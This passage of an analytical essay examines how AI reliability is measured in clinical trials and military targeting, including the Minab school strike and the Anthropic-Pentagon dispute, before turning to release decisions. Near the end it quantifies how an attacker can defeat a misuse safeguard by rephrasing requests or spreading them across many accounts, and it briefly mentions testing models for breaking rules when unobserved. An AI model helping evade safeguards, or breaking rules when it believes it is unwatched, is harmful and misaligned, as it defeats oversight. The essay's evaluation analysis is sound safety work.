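The trial also tested a somewhat different human-AI system from the 2025 study. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians and compared their results in the earlier study. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used the tool during that study. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% by the end of the study. If clinicians in the control group kept these habits, the trial would underestimate what the tool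 can do for clinicians who have never used it.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. At this rate, a network with 1,000 visits a day and red alerts in a third of them would get about 14 unsafe or inappropriate suggestions a day, so clinicians need to be able to overrule the tool.

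Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If success means that the tool gives good advice and the clinician follows it fully, the human-AI system succeeds on at most 19.5% of these alerts, although the tool alone succeeds on about 92%. Counting partial adherence would raise the maximum to 76.8%. The stricter definition may be closer to what patients need, because the experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

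The 92% describes only the red alerts. To measure the tool's overall reliability, evaluators would also have to count the problems it missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final signal for the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. The signals were informative, but a green one didn't mean the decision was sound. Some of these apparent errors will reflect disagreement among the physicians about what counts as an error.

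### Physicians who consult an AI

Physicians in the United States also left out good advice when they could question a much newer model. The updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment from April 2026. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six patient cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For two cases they could use only conventional resources such as web searches, for two they could also use GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

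Specialists rated thousands of possible actions in advance for how much good or harm they would do. A plan could err by including a harmful action or leaving out a beneficial one, and severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones. The score was 2PR/(P + R), where P is the weighted share of proposed actions that the specialists considered appropriate and R is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the plan included. A cautious plan with P = 0.9 and R = 0.5 would score 0.64.

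Physicians scored higher with access to AI than with conventional resources alone, but lower than leading models on their own. The physicians exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case with the AI and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4, because the physicians knew useful things that the model had missed.

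Some of the physicians' omissions may not have been mistakes. A physician might take a follow-up appointment for granted without writing it down, and the marking program often counted an implied action as missing. Physicians who used the AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but this comparison is less reliable than the randomised one because the physicians who chose to use it may differ in skill from those who didn't.

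Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems without physicians. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and over 80% of these errors were omissions. For patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, a fair comparison is doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

Advice can also lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians first made their own diagnoses and then saw an AI's suggestions. Individual physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes, but they sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. The paper's net benefit is the share of wrong diagnoses that physicians corrected minus the share of right diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones. This isn't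 the change in accuracy, because the two shares have different denominators.

If a physician working alone is right with probability a, and the AI's advice leads them to correct a share c of their mistakes and spoil a share m of their right answers, their accuracy with the AI is a + (1 − a)c − am. If c is 40% and m is 5%, a physician who is right 60% of the time alone improves to 73%, but one who is right 95% of the time drops to about 92%. At these rates, the advice helps only physicians who are right less than about 89% of the time alone. A trial with junior physicians could therefore overstate how much a tool would help senior ones, unless senior physicians are also better at rejecting bad advice.

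### Process errors and patient outcomes

These studies define failure in different ways, so their results can't be compared directly. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), which reports another randomised trial with physicians, counts a case as correct if the final diagnosis appears anywhere on the physician's list of possibilities. That suits rare diseases, where the aim is to get the physician to consider the right one, but a longer list is more likely to count as correct.

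| Study | What counts as failure | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Naming no relevant condition, or choosing the wrong level of care | Whether an ill person would act on the choice |
| Korom and colleagues | A physician's rating of 1 or 2 for part of the written record | Mistakes that the notes don't reveal |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Unresolved symptoms, unplanned care or an adverse event within 14 days | Later harm, and mistakes in patients who recover anyway |
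| Wu and colleagues | A plan with harmful actions or without beneficial ones | Whether anyone would carry out the plan |
| *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* | No correct diagnosis on the physician's list | Whether the physician would choose the right treatment |

Most of these definitions concern the process of care, meaning what people decide or write down. Only Agweyu and colleagues used patient outcomes as the main measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that process measures are easier to attribute to the AI, while outcomes such as death matter more but have many other causes.

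The Kenyan trial illustrates this trade-off. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better expert rating were about 70% higher with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This agrees with the 2025 study, although the experts in both studies judged written records. The tool did not significantly reduce treatment failure, and patients were equally satisfied with and without it. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said eight days later that they weren't feeling better. That difference could also be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

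Better decisions may have little visible effect on outcomes because most patients in primary care recover anyway. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but in the trial, treatment failed for only 2.0% of patients seen without it. If the two groups of patients were similar, at least 96% of the errors led to no recorded failure within 14 days. Some of these errors were probably harmless, such as prescribing an unnecessary vitamin, while others may cause harm later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, is unlikely to cause a stroke in the first two weeks.

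The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers sized it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.75%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require more than 130,000 patients, using the trial's own adjustment for similarity among patients who see the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues similarly estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

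Evaluators can learn more from a trial they can afford by counting process errors that have a well-established link to harm. For the triage assistant, a long delay before a patient with a heart attack sees a doctor would be a better error to count than an incomplete note. Such delays are more common than deaths, and they clearly matter.

A result that isn't statistically significant can still help an operator decide whether to use a tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and that the model costs about four US cents per patient. A clinic could reasonably keep using a tool that improves its records at that price, even though the trial didn't show that it improves patients' health. The clinic would still have to watch for rare harms, which the trial was too small to rule out.

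## Military targeting

An armed force that bombs a truck may never find out whether it was the right truck, whereas the Kenyan researchers could phone patients two weeks after a visit to ask whether they had recovered. Unlike a clinic, an armed force also faces an enemy who is trying to make its systems fail.

### Five tasks and their failures

Targeting includes at least five tasks, and software that is good at one may be poor at another.

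| Task | Examples of failure | User | Operator | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Missing a vehicle under a net, or marking a shadow as a vehicle | Image analyst | The intelligence unit that runs the sensors and software | Troops whom the missed vehicle later attacks |
| Classifying it | Calling a water tanker a missile launcher | Image analyst | The same intelligence unit | The tanker's driver and anyone nearby |
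| Ranking targets | Putting an empty warehouse above a launcher that is about to fire | Targeting officer | The command that runs the campaign | People in the launcher's range, and people near whatever moves up the list |
| Checking that information is current | Keeping a military label on a building that has become a school | Intelligence analyst | The agency that maintains the target database | Whoever uses the building now |
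| Engaging | Hitting the wrong place, or firing after civilians have arrived | Commander or weapon crew | The force that fields the weapon | Civilians and friendly troops |

Each task needs its own test. Evaluators can test detection and classification on stored images if they know what the images show. Ranking has no correct answer to check against, because two experienced officers may reasonably disagree about which target matters most. To test whether a system identifies old information, evaluators could plant out-of-date entries in a copy of the database and count how many it flags.

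Doing four of the tasks perfectly doesn't make up for failing at the fifth. Suppose software recognises a building, matches it to the right database entry, ranks it sensibly and guides a missile to within a metre of it. If the entry still describes a barracks five years after the building became a clinic, the missile will hit the clinic.

The US military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, supports several of these tasks. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike each target and generated attack plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

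Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did within Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a report that the command used Claude to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly. Nobody outside the military can work out which kind of failure to look for without knowing which of these tasks Claude performed.

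### When targets are rare

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. As with the sepsis alarms, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common launchers are.

| Vehicles in view | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 launchers and 500 others | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 20 launchers and 980 others | 18 | 49 | 27% |
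| 4 launchers and 980 others | 3.6 | 49 | 7% |

The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. With 20 launchers in view, the classifier labels 94.9% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 92.5% when half of them are launchers. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would find none of the launchers.

The share of correct alarms also falls as a campaign succeeds. If air strikes destroy 16 of the 20 launchers, the same classifier goes from being right about one alarm in four to one in fourteen. In July 2026, the head of Central Command reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted" (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A force that keeps searching at that stage should expect a larger share of its alarms to be false.

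The classifier would have to flag only about 0.2% of other vehicles, instead of 5%, for 90% of its alarms to be right with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles. Another solution is to add a second sensor. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, both sensors will flag about 16 launchers and two or three other vehicles, so 87% of their joint alarms will be right. The second sensor helps much less if both misclassify the same vehicles, such as a lorry carrying a long pipe.

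### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Targets were extremely rare for Patriot, a US system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, during the invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. British investigators found several causes, including classification criteria that were too broad, a probable fault in the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly, and the battery's lack of a full set of communications equipment. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.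 Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

If Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, two of the 11 objects it attacked were friendly aircraft. Yet only about one flight in 20,000 ended in a shootdown, a rate that would look excellent in most tests.

Soldiers supervised the Patriot batteries and could have stopped the launches, but the task force found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when most approaching objects are hostile and crews have no time to deliberate, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

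### Published accuracy figures

Militaries publish few accuracy figures for target recognition. The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

These figures are now at least two years old, and image recognition may have improved a lot since then. They also don't include a false-alarm rate, which an officer needs to know to decide whether to trust an alarm. If 60% means that Maven finds 12 of 20 launchers, then flagging 5% of other vehicles would make 20% of its alarms right, while flagging 0.5% would make 71% right. The figures don't cover ranking targets or checking for old information.

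In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had checked a sample of the people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants, and found that the program was right about 90% of the time. The magazine's sources said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, so at that rate about 3,700 of them would not have been militants. The 90% figure doesn't show how many militants the program missed. It also measures only whether the people marked belonged to an armed group, so a strike that killed a militant's whole family would not count as a failure. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts.

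Critics often have to judge language models by figures from outside military targeting. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark did not test targeting, and it predates current models, so it doesn't show how often one of them would misidentify a launcher when it has access to intelligence files. The wide range supports their point that reliability varies enormously between tasks.

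### Why the operating envelope is hard to fix and test

Unlike the rain a self-driving car encounters, an enemy will deliberately try to create conditions that the evaluators didn't test. A drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

An enemy can use cheap materials to make the classifier in the launcher example much less reliable. Suppose nets reduce the share of launchers it finds from 90% to 45%, and the enemy also sets out 200 decoys, of which the classifier flags 60%. The classifier now raises 9 true alarms and 169 false ones, so about 5% of its alarms are correct. Evaluators can ask their own troops to play the enemy, but this only measures how well the system copes with the tricks those troops think of.

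Some surroundings allow more deception than others. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) contrasts the open sky, where a sensor has few objects to tell apart, with a street in a ruined city, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A weapon could reasonably have a wide envelope over the ocean and none in that street.

Data on the targets is scarce. An army may have thousands of pictures of its own lorries but only a few dozen of a new enemy launcher, most of them from parades. It can add simulated images, but these may leave out mud and camouflage nets. Evaluators also need thousands of independent trials to establish a low failure rate, and a few dozen pictures can't provide them.

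Secrecy makes independent checks difficult. Publishing the conditions in which a system fails would help outside researchers, but it would also help the enemy decide when to move. This is a good reason to keep some results secret, though it applies less to a single total, such as the number of strikes in which investigators later found that the target was wrong.

Even the armed force may not know what it hit, because a burnt-out vehicle may be impossible to identify and the attackers often have no access to the site. Airwars, which records civilian harm, and The Independent asked US Central Command whether AI caused the error in a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi on 2 February 2024. A spokesperson referred them to an internal investigation. Families who can establish who died still can't establish how software contributed to a strike.

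Wrong targets are also easier to count than missed ones. Investigators can examine what a force struck to estimate roughly how many of its targets were wrong. They learn about a launcher that the software missed only if it fires or someone finds it later. A force could therefore use its own strikes to estimate what share of the software's alarms are right and still have no idea what share of launchers the software finds.

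### Human reviewers under time pressure

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work evenly around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry also write, citing a book on Maven, that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate, each of the 20 teams would have less than six minutes per target.

This arithmetic can't show how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target, because planners may have prepared much of the list months or years earlier. Preparing early gives reviewers more time, but the information is more likely to be out of date when it is used.

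The quality of the review matters most when false alarms outnumber true ones. Suppose reviewers examine the classifier's 67 alarms, of which 18 are true. Careful reviewers reject 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones, so they approve 17 launchers and five other vehicles. Hurried reviewers who reject only 30% of the false alarms approve 17 launchers and 34 other vehicles. A person approves every target in both cases, but the share of wrong targets rises from less than a quarter to two thirds.

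Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An interviewee in Responsible Statecraft attributes the risk to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question, and warns that reviewers may end up "rubber stamping" targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that reviewers had "exceedingly small" windows of time and that mistakes would follow.

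Giving reviewers more time helps only if they can get information that the system doesn't have. An analyst who spends an hour checking a target against the same outdated database that the system used will be more confident in approving it but no more accurate.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. Other reports give totals from 156 to 175.

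The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, a classification left over from when it belonged to the base. A preliminary US inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the cause was outdated intelligence.

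This was a failure to check that the information was current, which is a different task from recognising an object. The missile seems to have hit the building on the list. Even a perfectly accurate image classifier might have confirmed that a building stood at those coordinates without anyone noticing that it had become a school.

Three sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, officials ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the platform for developing targets displayed such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the software's alerts worked and people overrode them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

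The sources disagree about AI's role in the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. People who spoke to Semafor blamed humans. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos. O'Connor, however, summarises media reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

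Nobody has published evidence that an AI system chose the school or labelled it as military, but the evidence doesn't rule out a less direct role. Software that helps planners process 1,000 targets in a day could have moved an old entry up the list, or left people less time to check it. The military's own findings might settle this, but the Pentagon had not released its report by late November. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since.

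The Minab strike also shows why a low failure rate can be misleading. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If Minab had been the only strike on a wrong target, 99.99% of the strikes would have counted as successes.

### Rules for weapons and their testing

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, the military term for a user.

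The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define a single appropriate level, ban the weapons, or require a person to approve each target. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, developers must test it again.

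US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the officials have to decide what is reliable enough for each weapon.

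A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by people is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, so the directive's special review wouldn't have covered the Minab strike, whatever software helped to prepare the target list. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An analyst at the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

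Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 doesn't specify how states must test a weapon, set a permissible error rate or require states to publish the results. A reviewer still needs evidence of reliability, because a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in its intended surroundings may be unlawful there. States can also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

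The law also governs each attack, so a weapon's users must check the current target even if the weapon passed its review years ago. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The US offices that might do the testing have lost staff and authority. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In January 2026, a new Pentagon strategy gave a Barrier Removal Board the power to waive testing requirements that aren't in statute. The strategy also called for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

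A team could complete some kinds of test in thirty days. If it scored 100 realistic scenarios a day and found no failures in all 3,000, it could show that the failure rate in such scenarios was probably below one in 1,000. But it would not have time to train users, run field exercises and see how those users behave after weeks of relying on the model.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it named no office to ensure this and directed no funding to it. They support faster adoption and think many old barriers should have been removed sooner, but they object that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate the AI it adopts.

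Michigan Public (2026) reports that the office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians has also shrunk, and that the administration has sought to close it. Defenders of the change can argue that existing procedures were made for different conditions. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an analyst named Deptula doubts that targeting procedures from counter-insurgency would suit a war with a country like China, where the pace and scale would be very different. That is a reason to design and test new procedures for such a war, since there would be even less time to notice a school.

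On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), 128 states took part, and nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents of quick, binding rules. The agreement leaves open whether the new rules will be legally binding, as The News International reported in *'Killer robots'* (2026), so it creates no testing requirement yet.

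### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical for defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

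Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that remove people entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He didn't specify the weapon, the surroundings, which failures concerned him or what failure rate he would accept. He contrasted AI with the judgment of professional troops but didn't name a comparator for measuring reliability. His claim applies to the models of February 2026. Developers have since released more capable ones, but better scores in mathematics or coding don't show how often a model would mistake a tractor for a launcher.

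These gaps are easier to excuse in a refusal than in a decision to deploy, because a supplier doesn't need an exact failure rate to say that nobody has shown its product to be reliable enough. But without a definition of failure, neither side could tell when the joint research had succeeded.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell asked to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". He denied that the Pentagon wanted to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Toropin and O'Brien (2026) report in *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands* that Parnell gave no details of what the lawful purposes included.

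The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify how reliable software must be, such as whether it may misidentify one target in 100 or one in 10,000. The term "human involvement" is just as imprecise. It could mean that an officer spends half an hour on each target, or that a commander switches on a group of drones at dawn and learns in the evening what they attacked.

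The two sides' stated positions were close, since neither said it wanted weapons without human involvement now. They disagreed about who should have the power to decide and whether the contract should include the limit.

Missile defence shows how the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the task. A defence official said that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, and that Amodei's answer amounted to an offer to work it out by phone. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. A false alarm usually wastes an interceptor, whereas a missed warhead could destroy a city. It is therefore reasonable to accept many more false alarms in missile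 defence than from a drone over a town, provided that the interceptor can't hit an airliner.

The Pentagon also said it would keep a human "in the loop" on every decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative replied that having a person there was not enough and asked "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making?" The same question applies to the officer who approves a target from Maven.

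President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, but Central Command was still using it in Iran hours later. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. In May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Neither the contracts nor the change of suppliers produced a public measure of how reliable any of the models is for targeting.

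### AI compared with tired soldiers

Soldiers without AI also attack the wrong people. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, radio intercepts seemed to confirm it, and he authorised them to fire. They wounded two Rangers. In August 2021, according to Lawfare, a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, including seven children, after the military misidentified them. A military AI system should therefore not be judged against a perfect record.

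Software doesn't get tired after 20 hours, and it can apply the same checks to every target. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could also hold its fire when unsure, because it has no life to protect. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man is armed may be killed. These are good reasons to expect fewer errors of some kinds, but they don't show that any existing system makes fewer errors overall. In the 2024 figures, human analysts still outperformed Maven by 24 percentage points, though those figures don't measure how analysts perform at the end of a long shift.

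Ramos accepts that AI might have prevented his mistake by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions. But he objects to letting it make the decision in close combat because, he argues, AI calculates probabilities and can't exercise judgment. That doesn't show whether AI or soldiers make more mistakes, since a frightened soldier is also guessing. His better argument is that close combat is chaotic and full of deception, so a system's record elsewhere is weak evidence of how it would perform there.

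Critics drew a different argument from the Iran campaign, that faster targeting can outweigh a lower error rate. Suppose soldiers choose 100 targets a day and get 2% wrong, which makes two wrong strikes. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but allows 300 strikes a day, there are three wrong strikes, and more civilians may die even though each strike is more reliable. The opening of the Iran campaign was more than twice as fast as that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the error rate would have had to fall by more than half to keep the number of wrong strikes per day the same.

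The fighting in Iran was still going on nine months later, so it does not support one possible defense of the technology, that faster strikes may shorten a war and save lives overall. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. Former officials also said that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. If so, the systems met a requirement to produce many targets quickly, and that requirement was partly at fault.

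AI could do more for civilians if militaries used it to check targets as well as find them. Some targeting experts have proposed comparing every entry on a target list with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder. Public information showed a school at Minab. Software could repeat this check on thousands of entries every night, which no team of analysts could do. The check itself would need to be tested for missed schools and false alarms, and commanders would have to act on warnings, which they reportedly did not do at Minab.

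Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also thinks that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. To find out if AI makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, a military would have to investigate a random sample of strikes against similar targets planned with and without it, including strikes nobody had complained about.

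## What this implies for safety assessment

If a military investigated such a sample and found that AI-planned strikes hit fewer wrong targets, that would be a good reason to use the same software in similar campaigns. It wouldn't show that the language model inside the software was safe for a student asking about medicines, or for a company that lets the model run its servers. Many people conclude from results like this that nobody can declare a model safe in general.

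Variation between contexts is not enough to support that conclusion. A spelling checker might cause serious harm ten times as often in hospitals as in schools, but still only once in a billion uses. We could call it safe in general because even its worst use is acceptable. The argument therefore needs three premises:

1. A model's failures, and the harm they cause, vary with the task, the user and the surroundings.
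2. Calling a model safe in general means that its risk is acceptable in every use people are likely to make of it.
3. In some of those uses, the risk is too high or nobody has shown that it is low enough.

The medical and military cases are good evidence that failures and harm vary. The definition of "safe in general" is open to dispute, since it could mean that the average harm across all uses is low. By that definition, a chatbot that wrote millions of harmless recipes would count as safe even if it often gave dangerous advice about feverish babies. Whether some uses are too risky or untested depends on the system. Today's general-purpose models have such uses, because people use them for many things that nobody has tested. A program that only reads chest X-rays may have none, if every hospital that uses it has checked it.

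### Release decisions and dangerous capabilities

Developers could argue that they can't avoid a general judgment because they have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows all its uses. Suppose a developer expects 100 million uses a month. For 99% of them, it has evidence that serious harm occurs at most once in a million uses. The other million uses are unforeseen, and the developer can show only that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The foreseen uses could cause up to about 100 serious harms a month, and the unforeseen ones up to 1,000.

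The developer can still act sensibly by releasing the model to 1% of users first. That would reduce the limit for unforeseen uses to 10 harms a month and reveal what some of those uses are. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends this approach because test conditions never perfectly match actual use. The developer has then judged a release acceptable on particular terms: a certain model version, certain users, and the ability to withdraw the model.

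Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. So before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, to estimate how dangerous it could become in areas such as biology and hacking. Outside assessors reviewed the method and results instead of repeating the expensive training.

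Another reply is that some dangers come from what a model can do no matter who uses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could make this judgment without knowing what most customers would use Astra for.

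This reply is correct, but it does not show that anyone can declare a model safe in general. That would require covering every realistic use, while a single one is enough to show that a model is dangerous. The reply does support narrower general claims. A model that can't help anyone design a pathogen, however skilfully they ask, is safe in that respect for every user. Such claims become harder to make as models improve. OpenAI can't make one about Astra and hacking, so it has to rely on safeguards, and how well those work depends on who is trying to get around them.

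### Which users to test for each danger

The relevant users and conditions change with the danger:

| Danger | Users and conditions for the test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | Ordinary users under ordinary conditions | How often uses end in failure, overall and for each group |
| Misuse | Skilled, determined people who want to cause harm | The most the model can do for them, with and without safeguards |
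| Harmful action by the model itself | Long, realistic tasks that the model can't distinguish from real work | Whether it breaks rules when it has the chance |

To measure accidental error, evaluators need users like the volunteers in the British trial, who often left out important symptoms. A doctor would leave out fewer, and someone trying to break the chatbot would ask questions that few patients ask.

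Testing safeguards with ordinary users would reveal little about misuse, because few of them want to cause harm. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An attacker who can rephrase the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, and after 500 attempts the chance is over 99%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal would do better. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance per account is about 5%, but an attacker with 100 accounts could still make 500 attempts.

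The relevant measure for misuse is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because an attacker needs only one success. Low reliability therefore offers little protection against misuse. An airline wants its agent to get every refund right, but an attacker who can retry freely might be satisfied with an agent that completes one break-in out of ten.

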